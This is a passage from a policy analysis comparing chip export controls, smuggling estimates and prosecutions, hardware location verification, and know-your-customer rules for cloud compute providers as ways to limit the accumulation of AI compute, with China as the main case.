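| Draft rule, March 2026 | Size of the buyer's cluster | About 2,500 H100-equivalents | Withdrawn |

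### What reached China

The H200 rule gives some evidence of what happens when a government relaxes a border control. Few H200s went to China in the first six months. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on July 14, 2026 that there had been only "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026), although the United States had been licensing more buyers (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026).

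The first substantial deliveries came that summer. By August 19, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). A few other Chinese companies expected similar shipments.

*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H200s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. The 10,000 that each company actually received would need almost ten months.

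China seems to have caused much of the difference. Beijing was blocking imports of the chips and only loosened the block in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Most of the licensed chips have to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so keeping the chips there doesn't affect the American license.

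Nvidia does not expect the trade to grow soon. In August, even after the first shipments, it forecast no data center revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). Its forecast for the following quarter, reported in November, also excluded China (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*). At the H100's release price, the 20,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent received would cost $680 million, less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue for a single quarter.

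Few chips crossed the border, but this is poor evidence that the January 2026 rule restrains accumulation. The US had already agreed to quantities well above the 32,500 chips in the example, and China turned most of them away, apparently to protect its own chip industry. If China changes its policy, the US rule as written would allow many more to be exported.

### What "preemptively" means

The claim about timing in premise 5 is the weak part of the argument. Al Ramiah and colleagues count KYC checks and chip licensing as "proactive" enforcement, which they compare to withholding tax from wages before a worker can fail to pay. They count fines and the seizure of illicit chips as "reactive", like collecting back taxes. By their own classification, all three tools in this comparison can be preemptive.

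A domestic license to buy chips comes before the purchase, just as an export license comes before the shipment. A know-your-customer check can likewise come before a customer gets access to rented compute. If the regulator refuses at that point, the customer never gets the compute. Domestic licensing and know-your-customer rules act late only if the law is written to let people acquire compute before they are checked.

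Border controls do act earlier in a narrower sense. Refusing a shipment keeps the chips out of the country, whereas a cloud company that turns away a suspicious customer still has chips in its data center that another customer could use or the local government could seize. Keeping chips out is especially useful if the danger threshold later falls, because fewer chips will already be abroad.

Export controls also depend on checks after delivery. Under the system that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, buyers would report how they use the chips, officials would inspect major sites, and identifiers in the chips would show whether they were in the right place. These checks are needed because a buyer can get a license honestly and then sell the chips to someone else. They would detect accumulation after it has happened, much as an inspection under a domestic license would.

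The January 2026 rule makes it even harder to separate the tools by timing, because it puts KYC rules inside the export license. The exporter has to tell BIS how the buyer in China screens its own customers, so the border control relies on that buyer's checks. The exporter must also list any intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its customers may transfer model weights trained on them to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission.

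Al Ramiah and colleagues could fairly reply that they were defending their proposed international quotas, not American policy. Those quotas do not exist yet, and enforcing them would require someone to add up each buyer's purchases from every supplier in every country, including Chinese chipmakers. The AI Diffusion Rule, which set annual limits for buyers and allocations for countries, was probably the closest to such a system, but only one government wrote it, and the next administration scrapped it four months later.

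### When the policy changes

Premise 3 depends on the exporting government remaining willing to maintain controls, and critics challenge it on this point. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent US policy "inconsistent and mercurial". The Trump administration scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, then relaxed controls on the H200 and imposed a 25% tariff on it. Meanwhile, Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would tighten controls by making companies verify where their chips are. Chatham House argues that both the Biden and Trump administrations treated chips as something to withhold or bargain with for geopolitical advantage, and that such controls work only as long as Washington is willing to maintain them.

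A government that bargains over chip exports may sell chips it was supposed to withhold, in return for money or investment that doesn't make the buyer's cluster less dangerous. A tariff gives Washington a financial reason to approve exports, and the March draft would have let the owners of very large clusters meet part of the requirement by investing in America.

Policy may soon change again. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, are already investigating Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers and the administration's licensing of them, according to MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*. Chatham House warns that the changes in policy make decisions difficult for allies the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, whose companies supply the machines and chips that the controls depend on.

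Defenders of export controls reply that every kind of law can change. President Trump also revoked the 2023 order that required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers, so unreliable politics is no reason to prefer KYC rules. Defenders also argue that a temporary refusal to export chips still gains time. This was part of the reasoning behind the AI Diffusion Rule, and even Chatham House accepts that export controls seem to have limited the compute available to Chinese companies, although it notes that DeepSeek still built a highly competitive model.

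The reply about time is partly convincing, but a year's delay is valuable only if someone uses the year to make AI safer. The other reply, that all laws can change, is true, but a stricter export policy stops only future shipments and can't recover chips already delivered to another country. Under domestic licensing, the chips remain on the government's territory, so if it issues licenses too freely, it can withdraw them or shut down the data centers. A cloud company can also cut off a customer it should have refused.

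## How well border controls have held

Chip export controls can reduce accumulation even if some chips get through. The US controls have done so if China, their main target, has less compute than it would have had without them. Nobody can observe how much it would have had, so researchers rely on estimates of what China has, signs of what it would have bought, and rough counts of smuggled chips.

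### China's compute with and without controls

Epoch AI's estimate that China has received about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 relies mainly on customs records. This works because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so most of the supply leaves from there. China's share of the chips is higher, about 18%, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the estimate. These shares imply that the average AI chip in China supplies about half as much compute as the average chip elsewhere. The gap with the United States is growing, since American buyers took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% over the whole period.

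Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, quotes Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who put China's share of "global computing capacity" at 21% and the United States' at 46%. Wu did not limit these figures to AI chips, so they may include ordinary servers and don't necessarily contradict Epoch AI's lower estimate for China.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, projected in 2025 that if the United States banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026, it would obtain 31 times as much new compute as China. If it let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a less powerful version of one of Nvidia's best chips, the ratio would fall below 4. If other American companies sold comparable chips too, China could come out slightly ahead. The projection for a ban assumes no smuggling, so it probably overstates what real controls achieve.

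The H200 sales that Washington has allowed since January 2026 give a better idea of demand. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the new rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, and notes reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so filling those orders would have roughly doubled the total compute China had at the end of 2025. But buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need. Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November. Beijing's block on imports explains much of that shortfall, so the shortfall is weak evidence of the effect of American controls.

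Chinese developers seem to be short of chips. In *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), Yang, Asia bureau chief of The Information, says that DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than compute to spend it on. This is one reporter's account of two companies, and nobody has published the financial records that would confirm it. But it helps to rule out lack of money as the explanation for China's small share of AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, but money no longer seems to be the main limit for companies like DeepSeek and Moonshot.

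### Estimates of smuggled chips

In 2025, the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, published an early estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that smugglers brought about 140,000 banned chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. They multiplied the number of vendors who sold banned chips in China by the number of chips each vendor seemed to sell. By Epoch AI's conversion, 140,000 chips is about 103,000 H100-equivalents, because many of the chips were older and slower A100s.

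Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of smuggling. Using two methods, it estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The diversion method starts with the chips that indictments and news investigations described as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduces this total for allegations that might be false and increases it for undetected smuggling. The resale method follows CNAS in multiplying the number of vendors by sales per vendor, and adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, and the final estimate blends them.

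The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because both may count some of the same chips. The biggest unknown is the detection rate, the share of diverted chips that public sources have revealed. Epoch AI guesses that it is between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%. It based this guess partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips. For the same set of known cases, a 10% rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate.

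The chip research firm SemiAnalysis gave a larger figure on November 12 in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), which reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Three weeks later, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) repeated the figure and added some supporting trade data. The figure comes from a model of chip production and shipments that the firm sells to subscribers. The firm has not published the calculation, a range or the period covered.

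The number of H100-equivalents that 1.5 gigawatts could power depends on which chips used the electricity. An H100 needs about a kilowatt, so 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.5 million of them. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* also gives a figure of up to 1.5 million chips. Newer chips do more work per watt. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that 15 million H100-equivalents of assorted chips need over 10 gigawatts. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would power up to 2.25 million H100-equivalents.

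| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | Not stated; published November 2026 | 1.5 to 2.25 million, by conversion | None given |

Timing may explain part of the difference between the last two rows. Epoch AI's median for 2025 alone is 480,000. If smugglers kept up that pace, the total would reach about 1.1 million by the end of 2026, still well below SemiAnalysis's estimate.

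H100-equivalents also leave out some differences between chips. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the conversion divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. It can therefore overstate how useful a chip with slow memory is for training or for answering users.

According to trade data cited by Nanos and colleagues, China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made, so a server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. The same customs category includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. But the servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which Nanos and colleagues say only AI hardware could explain. Those averages are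 good evidence that many were AI servers, but they can't establish how many contained banned chips.

### Prosecutions and open investigations

Courts have confirmed far less smuggling than these estimates suggest. Two cases account for almost 90% of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of known diversions, one involving servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro and the other involving chips that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported. Neither case has gone to trial.

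#### Super Micro

The March 2026 indictment alleges that three people linked to Super Micro arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, at least $510 million worth went on to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. Prosecutors also say the defendants showed inspectors thousands of non-working replicas in place of the real servers.

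One defendant, a former Super Micro contractor, pleaded guilty in October. The company's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and a former sales manager is a fugitive, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its compliance process.

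On December 8, prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the case. They allege that Shao financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says the defendants acted partly on Megaspeed's behalf. Shao is also a fugitive.

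#### Megaspeed

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented many of them to Chinese companies, which was generally legal. In late 2025, Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all of the rest, but did not give a number. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and prosecutors have not charged it.

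Nvidia has an interest in what its own audit finds. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company "counted every one". Nvidia told US officials that its auditors had visited eight data center operators, but two of the eight denied having any of Megaspeed's servers.

Epoch AI's list counts the 50,000 missing chips as about 111,000 H100-equivalents. If Nvidia's later count was right and the chips were in Southeast Asia all along, the total for known cases would fall from 282,000 to 171,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted no chips.

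In February 2025, Singapore began its own investigation into possible false declarations about where servers were going. Police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed offenses relating to the declarations, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). They gave Huang a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information and barred her from returning to Singapore. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues. Separately, Singapore charged four people and four companies between February 2025 and July 2026 with offenses that include fraud in the purchase of servers.

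#### Smaller cases

Taiwanese prosecutors say smugglers sent 64 servers with Nvidia B300 chips through Japan on the way to China. Officials stopped 56 because of problems with the documents, but 8 got through, and 74 reached China in all (Morales, 2026, *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China*). Customs checks can catch some shipments, at least when the paperwork is wrong.

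The US Justice Department said in December 2025 that Operation Gatekeeper had broken up a ring that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Many were H200s, and The Wire China points out that President Trump announced the same day that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. Some of the chips counted in the smuggling estimates might therefore qualify for a license today.

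Public trade and procurement records show much smaller quantities. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutions. C4ADS thinks these findings almost certainly understate the total, because it counted only chips explicitly named in the records.

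### Chips made in China

Smuggling casts doubt on the claim that a government can stop chips at the border. Export controls also assume that the buyer cannot make the chips itself, which is less certain now that China has its own factories.

Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer, obtained more than 2.9 million dies for its Ascend chips from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in violation of export controls. Dies are the pieces of silicon inside a finished chip. Huawei's 910B uses one, and its more advanced 910C uses two. Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast 805,000 for 2025. If nearly all the 2024 chips were 910Bs, the two years of output would require about 2 million dies, so TSMC's dies could have supplied all of it. SemiAnalysis says production would have been much lower without them.

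Huawei's main Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, struggled to start production because of controls on chipmaking equipment. Memory is another bottleneck, since most high-bandwidth memory comes from abroad. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia that year. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. Huawei's output could still grow over that period, but more slowly than Nvidia's.

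Satellite images support a similar conclusion. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's flagship site can supply up to 286 megawatts to its AI hardware. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei's chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's. Cottier and Bye expect the site to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

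#### Do controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Jensen Huang argues that the controls hand the Chinese market to Chinese competitors. In an April 2026 interview quoted in Futurum's *Escape Velocity* (2026), he compared this to the American telecommunications industry, which he said policy had driven out of most of the world. Huang has a financial interest in the argument, but the mechanism is plausible. A Chinese developer that can't buy Nvidia chips has to buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei revenue and gives programmers a reason to write software for its chips.

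Patel and colleagues make a milder version of the argument. They support some restrictions on China but think that letting Chinese companies rent American chips abroad makes China slightly less motivated to use its own chips.

Defenders of the controls can point to Beijing's block on H200 imports as evidence that the Chinese government already wants self-sufficiency and that more exports are unlikely to change its mind. However much it wants to make its own chips, China would still have to obtain the necessary machines and memory.

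The two sides are partly talking about different controls. A ban on chip sales gives Huawei more customers, but a ban on chipmaking machines limits how many chips it can produce for them. The United States could sell China more chips while still withholding the machines. So far the limits on production seem to have mattered more, because Huawei's share of output is tiny even though it has a large protected market. That could change after 2028 if Chinese companies learn to make advanced memory and lithography machines. Nobody knows whether they would be learning more slowly without the controls.

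### Finding chips after delivery

The usual response to smuggling is to call for better enforcement. Ansari points out that export controls rely on someone being able to verify who uses a chip after the sale and detect its diversion through other countries, but the controls provide no way to do either. Ansari proposes building checks into the hardware to close this gap. The simpler options are more inspections and better records.

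#### Inspections

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that BIS's budget is far smaller than the value of the trade it polices. More money would pay for more inspectors, but inspectors abroad would still depend on the cooperation of the local government and the owner of the chips. BIS's visit to Megaspeed in June 2025, for example, was voluntary. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it prosecutes fraud under its own laws.

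The US and Singapore cooperated poorly with each other. The US investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says it first learned of American interest in the company on the day of the inspection. Singapore has repeatedly asked the US authorities for help getting information from Super Micro, and says it has received little.

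So although a border control can work without the targeted government's help, it may still need the help of every government along the route.

#### Chip registries

A registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and declared location, and update the record whenever someone sold or moved the chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues include one in their proposal. The main benefit of a registry is that inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of the ones the owner chose to show them.

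Suppose that 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips really were missing. An inspector who picked ten serial numbers at random and asked to see those chips would find at least one missing with this probability:

1 − (86,000 / 136,000)¹⁰ ≈ 0.99

An inspector could detect a large diversion by checking a small sample of chips. If only 1% of the chips were missing, the inspector would need to check about 460 to have a 99% chance of finding one that was missing.

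The replicas in the Super Micro case show why reading the label isn't enough for an inspector. A better check would be to have the chip sign a random number with a secret key stored in its hardware, because a replica or a different chip could not produce that signature.

Even a good registry would miss chips whose first sale nobody recorded, and inspections could detect a diversion only after it had happened. The registry would still make repeated diversion harder, because the seller could refuse further orders from a buyer who failed an inspection.

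#### Location verification

Location verification would let a chip prove roughly where it is without a visit. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

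Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 600 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, so the real distance is probably below 400 kilometers. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds, and a smuggler could only make it take longer.

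The method can show whether a chip is in Malaysia or Shanghai, but not which building it is in. Every millisecond of delay from network equipment or an indirect cable route adds 150 kilometers to the maximum distance. The method therefore works poorly near a border, for example in northern Vietnam, unless several trusted servers are nearby. A slow connection can also make a chip in its declared location look too far away, so a failed test justifies an investigation but doesn't prove smuggling.

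The chip's key must also stay secret, because anyone who copied it could respond to a location check from somewhere else. A chip disconnected from the internet can't respond, though the seller would notice and could stop supplying the buyer. Location checks don't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia, since those chips are where they should be.

The Chip Security Act would require location verification for controlled chips. As first introduced in May 2025, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to impose the requirement. Congress was still considering the bill in 2026, and it will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Even if the bill passes, location verification would be most useful for chips sold afterwards and would do little about the hundreds of thousands that may already be in China.

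### How much the controls have delayed accumulation

#### Case A: a state with no advanced chip factory

Nearly all the evidence about smuggling concerns China, so any conclusion about other states is indirect. China has unusual advantages as a destination. Selling restricted chips is legal there, and Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors online in 2024. A smaller state might have to find its own middlemen, and its orders would stand out more.

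But the quantities in the Chinese cases are large compared with what one training run needs. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same ratio, the $510 million of servers that allegedly reached China in a few weeks would equal about 29,000, almost the 32,500 needed for a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

If the allegation is true, a rich state with a similar network could accumulate enough chips for such a run in well under a year. The controls probably would not make the run impossible, but they would make the chips more expensive (smuggled ones can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price) and expose the people involved to prison.

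Border controls look more effective against much larger accumulations, because no case on Epoch AI's list comes close to 500,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the largest clusters in the March 2026 draft rule. The controls look much less effective if better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to 900, because several small smuggling cases already involve more than that.

#### Case B: China

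Judging from Epoch AI's comparison of China's legal imports and domestic production with known smuggling cases, China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. World capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If China's legal and domestic supply grew at the same rate, the smuggled chips saved it the following amounts of time.

| Smuggled chips, in H100-equivalents | Share of China's total compute | Time gained |
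|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low estimate) | 19% | About 2 months |
| 660,000 (median) | 35% | About 4 months |
| 1.6 million (high estimate) | 57% | 8 to 9 months |

Smuggling on this scale is serious, but it has not closed the gap with the United States, which has seven to nine times as much compute. If compute doubles about every seven months, that is a lead of 20 to 22 months. The controls explain some of this lead, but American companies also have more revenue and started with more chips. The reported orders for two million H200s give a rough idea of how much the controls contributed. If Nvidia had filled these orders and China had let the chips in, China's compute would have doubled, which is equal to about seven months of growth.

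The evidence is therefore consistent with a delay of several months to perhaps two years, but is not enough to narrow that range. If 10²⁶ FLOP is the threshold for dangerous accumulation, the evidence suggests that the controls did not prevent it. At the median estimate, China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for 57 runs of that size at once. Without smuggled chips, it would still have had enough for 36.

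## Know-your-customer rules for companies that rent out compute

A company that rents out chips keeps them in its data center and can cut a customer off at any time, whereas a seller loses control of the chips it exports. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, an idea from banking, use the provider's control by requiring it to check its customers and, in some versions, to refuse certain customers.

When a company opens an account at an American bank, the bank has to identify the company's beneficial owners, the people who control it or own at least 25% of it, directly or through other companies. If a holding company in Cyprus owns the company, and one person in Dubai owns the holding company, the bank needs that person's name. The bank then judges how risky the customer is, watches the account for activity that doesn't fit the stated business, and reports anything suspicious to the Financial Crimes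 Enforcement Network, an office of the US Treasury. A bank that can't identify a customer is supposed to turn it away. Most other countries have similar rules, based on standards from the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989.

### Egan and Heim's proposal

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar duties for American companies that rent out AI chips. The duties would apply only to customers whose total compute passed a threshold, and the paper suggested setting it at about the amount used to train GPT-4. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment sent to BIS two months later, supported a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

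Providers already have the figures they need, because they bill by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour). At 40% utilization, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s. At $5 per chip-hour, the price Heim and Egan assumed, the run would cost $350 million.

Egan and Heim wanted providers to set warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer with 32,500 H100s would reach the first on day 45 and the second on day 72 of a 90-day run. If the provider hadn't finished its checks when the customer reached the threshold, it would have to end the customer's access. Egan and Heim expected this to be rare, because anyone who wants thousands of chips has to negotiate with a sales team, so the provider can do the checks before the work starts.

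A customer's bill gives only a rough measure of a training run. It doesn't show utilization, so a provider that assumed the chips ran at full speed would count 10²⁶ FLOP after 36 days instead of 90. The bill also includes compute used for experiments, and Egan and Heim note that developing a model may take two to four times as much compute as the final training run. Both errors make the checks happen early, which is safer than late.

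The provider would record each large customer's registration papers, address, tax number and directors, along with the name, birth date, nationality and home address of each beneficial owner. It would ask what the compute was for and whether the customer planned to sublet it. It would check the answers against government registries and keep a record of each large request it granted or refused.

The provider would keep most of this information. It would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile, for example because it was on the Entity List, couldn't explain where its money came from, or wanted far more compute than the leading models needed.

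Egan and Heim saw their scheme as a way to close a gap in export controls. In 2023, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy H100s could still rent them from an American provider. Egan and Heim wanted BIS to require a license before a provider sold above-threshold compute to a company on the Entity List. But they opposed a ban on all Chinese customers because they thought it would push those customers toward Chinese chips or less regulated providers.

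They also argued that rented compute allows more precise control. A few H100s in China are harmless, but someone there could combine many small purchases into a large cluster, so an export rule has to restrict small purchases too. A provider can let a customer rent a few chips but refuse to rent it a few thousand.

### The proposed rule of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its own know-your-customer rule in January 2024. The agency's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) presents the rule mainly as a defense against foreign hackers who use American cloud services, and mentions the training of large AI models as one of the dangers.

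*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), reproduced by AGORA, sets no compute threshold for the identity checks. It would cover every American company that rents out processing, storage or networks, including through free trials. Each provider would have to write a "customer identification program" describing how it verifies foreign customers. The rule would not apply to accounts where the customer and all beneficial owners are American.

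Before opening an account for anyone else, the provider would have to collect the names, addresses and contact details of the customer and its beneficial owners, along with the means of payment. It would then have to verify their identities and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to do the same checks. The provider would decide for itself, in its written program, when to refuse or close the account of a customer it couldn't verify.

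A separate part of the proposed rule would give providers 15 days to report any deal with a foreign customer that could lead to the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks. The report would include the training run's estimated number of operations, its start and end dates, and how the customer protected the model's weights. According to *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a guide to the proposal by the law firm Gibson Dunn, the duty would apply when the provider knew about such a deal or was aware that one was highly probable. The customer would not have to wait for permission to start training.

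The Commerce Secretary would also gain the power to forbid providers to serve a foreign person if there were reasonable grounds to think that person was using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. The Secretary could do the same for customers in a whole country. But providers would have at least 180 days to comply, long enough for a customer with 32,500 H100s to complete two runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Commerce could also use other powers to review individual deals and block those that threaten national security.

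The proposal seems to have stalled. Two years after the comment period closed in April 2024, Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, still listed that as the latest step, and AGORA listed the rule as not enacted. The training reports came from the 2023 executive order, which has been revoked. The identity checks come from an earlier order, which President Trump signed in January 2021, so the revocation did not remove their legal basis. When BIS acted on rented compute in November 2026, it used export licenses instead.

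### Industry objections

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud providers, data centers and web hosts, asked Commerce to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the definition of a cloud service was so vague that it could include blogging platforms and online storage. A provider also can't know which customers are foreign until it checks them, so it would probably have to identify all of them, including Americans.

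A compute threshold answers most of this objection. Heim and Egan thought that fewer than a dozen organizations trained models with close to 10²⁶ FLOP, and a blogging platform would use far less compute than that. However, if regulators had to lower the threshold because algorithms improved, compute providers would have to check many more customers.

The coalition also thought that Commerce had badly underestimated the cost. Commerce assumed that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition cited a 2022 survey of global banks, which found that a KYC review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. Costs like that could ruin a web host with a million small customers, but $4,500 is about 0.001% of a compute provider's $350 million contract.

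The coalition's most serious objection was that nobody had shown that identity checks work. It quoted a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security, which concluded that the checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called KYC requirements costly and "ineffective at reducing abuse of IaaS at scale". In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology think tank ITIF supported the government's goal but also expected its methods to be ineffective.

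These objections are about hacking. A hacker may need only one cheap server for an afternoon and can rent it with a stolen identity. Someone who wants 32,500 H100s for three months has to negotiate a contract and find $350 million, which is much harder under a false name. The objections are therefore weak evidence against KYC for large training runs, although nobody has tested KYC on such runs either.

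Privacy is another concern. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites ITIF's view that KYC for cloud companies is incompatible with other regulations, such as privacy rules. Egan and Heim designed their scheme so that a provider would never look at a customer's code or data. The provider would still have to collect home addresses and identity numbers, but only from the people behind a few very large customers.

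Egan and Heim accept the coalition's argument that customers might leave for foreign providers if the United States acted alone. They propose that the United States persuade its allies to adopt the same rules, and say it could ultimately threaten to withhold chips from countries that refuse. In that case, KYC rules would depend on export controls to work abroad.

### Does KYC prevent accumulation or only detect it?

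The answer depends on what the provider has to do once it has checked the customer. The main proposals differ on this.

| Proposal | Who is checked | When the provider must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Any customer above a compute threshold | If the checks are incomplete at the threshold, or another rule bars the customer |
| BIS, January 2024 | Foreign customers of any size | If its own program requires this, or Commerce bars the customer |
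| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Any customer above a compute threshold | If the customer is unverified |

The BIS proposal would detect accumulation of compute but not prevent it. A foreign company that gave its real name and paid its bills could train a model of any size, and the government would learn of it from a report. The other two proposals require providers to refuse some customers, but a company that identifies itself honestly would still pass an identity check.

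To prevent accumulation, a KYC scheme also needs a rule about which customers may not have the compute, or how much anyone may have. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest linking KYC to a licensing system, so that only approved users could get enough compute to train the most advanced models. Egan and Heim would use the checks to enforce export controls and any safety standards the government made mandatory. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the 2024 paper *Governing Through the Cloud* similarly treats compute providers as enforcers of AI rules as well as record keepers.

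#### Why an early refusal matters

The power to switch off a customer in the middle of a run is less useful than it sounds. Suppose a provider stops a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 80%. Using the equation from Ho and colleagues, in which capability rises by 0.168 times the natural logarithm of compute, the customer loses:

0.168 × ln(1 / 0.8) ≈ 0.04 points of capability

Algorithmic progress adds about 0.3 points a year, so the customer loses roughly six weeks. If the provider stops the run at 50%, the customer loses almost five months. The loss might be somewhat larger, because the unfinished model would miss the final stages of training. But a customer that had copied the weights could finish the run elsewhere.

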